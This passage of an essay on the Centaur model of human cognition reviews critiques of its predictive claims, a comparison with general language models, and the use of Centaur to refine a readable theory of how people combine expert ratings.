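People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose (Hick's law). Binz and colleagues used each model's choice probabilities to calculate how uncertain each choice was, and reported that Centaur's uncertainty accounted for people's response times better than the other models' did. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this measure is calculated only from the choice probabilities. If Hick's law holds, a model that predicts choices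 well will automatically do well on response times, even if it doesn't explain why thinking takes time.

### Behavior without cognition

Orr and colleagues describe Centaur as a step toward a unified model of behavior "*sans* cognition". They contrast it with older programs such as Soar and ACT-R, which are meant to explain many tasks with one set of mental mechanisms, such as a particular kind of memory. Centaur specifies no such mechanisms. It is a phenomenological model in the sense used for the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

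They also argue that Centaur would fit almost any behavior that follows a pattern, human or not. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. If people did behave in these ways, the theories would be wrong, but the same training method would produce a Centaur that fit the behavior.

Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur does not predict everything equally well. In one experiment, participants guessed the moves of other people or an artificial player in simple economic games. When Centaur took the participants' place, it guessed people's moves correctly 64 percent of the time and the artificial player's only 35 percent of the time. Human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict.

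This result answers a different objection from the one Orr and colleagues raise. They are criticizing the method that produced Centaur, which is as flexible as adding epicycles. The trained model, like Ptolemy's finished model of Mars, makes definite predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Centaur's success is therefore good evidence that people's choices follow patterns that carry over from one experiment to another, but poor evidence about which mental processes produce those patterns.

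### Can a general model do as well?

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that Centaur's success doesn't require training on human choices. They gave five general language models the two-step task and estimated how well each predicted people's choices. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored about 0.54, compared with Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). The difference of 0.028 was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.095). The other four models were significantly worse than Centaur, but all five did better than the specialized model, which scored 0.61.

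The comparison is only approximate. Da Pelo and colleagues could not read the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each choice 150 times and counted the answers. They also had to use Centaur's published results to estimate how much its scores varied. A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 300 choices.

A more serious problem is that the general models could consult a file that listed, for each trial, which aliens would give treasure. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's rewards from the file, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, which is almost as bad as guessing (0.693). The general models therefore needed information that neither Centaur nor the human participants had when making a choice. The experiment doesn't show that a general model can match Centaur under the same conditions.

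Da Pelo and colleagues make a better case when they compare Centaur with how psychologists think people do the task. On that account, people update their estimates a little after each reward, plan by considering where each spaceship usually goes, and hold only three or four items in memory. No one has shown that Centaur has a built-in mechanism for any of these. It may still do something equivalent to planning inside its layers, but finding out would require examining its internal activity.

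### Using Centaur to improve a readable theory

Binz and colleagues' most interesting proposal is to use Centaur to find out what a simpler theory has missed, which does not require Centaur to explain anything.

When a theory wrongly predicts a person's choice, psychologists usually can't tell whether the theory is at fault or the person chose more or less at random. If a more accurate model predicts the same choice well, the choice was probably not random, and the theory has missed something. Scientific regret minimization is the method of collecting these cases and looking for what they have in common. Training the more accurate model normally takes a very large data set, but Centaur makes the method possible with small experiments.

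Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people choose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, have each rated both products as positive (1) or negative (0). The researchers first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain people's choices. One explanation it generated was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

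They turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better). In all the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it.

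Suppose the experts, from most to least reliable, rate the products like this:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Counting positive ratings favors B, by 2 to 1. Following the most reliable expert favors A. Binz and colleagues represent this second rule by giving the experts weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so A gets 1 point and B gets 0.375. They then replaced the strict order of the two rules with a mixture, in which the second rule has a share *σ* that can differ from person to person. A still gets 1 point, while B gets

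2(1 − *σ*) + 0.375*σ* = 2 − 1.625*σ*

A therefore wins if *σ* is greater than about 0.62. The new formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can read it.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb, whereas an earlier study had suggested that they add up weighted ratings. But the combination is also a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 1 − *σ*/2, 1 − 3*σ*/4 and 1 − 7*σ*/8. The version they rejected had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and their result shows that people's weights differ from these. Centaur helped them find a better description of the choices, but the mental process is still underdetermined, because mixing two rules and using one weighted sum give the same formula.

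### Helping to explain without explaining

The example does show that a model can contribute to an explanation without being one. Astronomers learned that their account of Mercury was missing something by comparing the planet's predicted and observed positions. Human choices are much noisier than planetary positions, so psychologists need a way to tell which errors in their theories' predictions matter, and an accurate predictor can provide one. The predictor doesn't have to work like a mind for this purpose, and it doesn't matter much if it behaves strangely when it makes its own choices.

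It matters which patterns Centaur uses. If it predicts a choice from someone's habit of pressing the same key, its advantage over a theory of learning may have nothing to do with learning. Psychologists could check this by giving Centaur only the list of keys, as Liu and Ding did, and setting aside the choices it still predicts well.

Centaur may be less useful for planning experiments, another use that Binz and colleagues suggest. Researchers would first try different designs on Centaur to see which is likely to produce the largest effect. Namazova and colleagues agree that a simulator could be valuable for this even if nobody understands how it works, and they compare such a simulator to AlphaFold. But it would have to generate realistic behavior in new experiments, and they found that Centaur often fails to do so even in familiar ones.

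Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, review Centaur alongside a large network that predicts activity in the visual cortex of mice. The mouse network also captures information about the types of neurons and how they connect, but Serre and Pavlick say this does not show how the cortex computes. They use the example of Ptolemy to warn that even perfect predictions would not be an explanation.

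Serre and Pavlick suggest looking inside neural networks for ideas to test on brains. For example, researchers have found that adding a certain pattern of activity to a language model makes it answer "good" with the opposite, "bad", and that adding another makes it answer with the Spanish word, "bueno". The same patterns work for other words. If the brain stores relations between concepts in a similar way, scientists should be able to find corresponding patterns in recordings of people's brain activity. Serre and Pavlick think such ideas are worth testing even if the brain turns out to work differently. Binz and colleagues also hope to examine Centaur's internal activity for hypotheses about how people process information. They would then have to test those hypotheses in new experiments on people.
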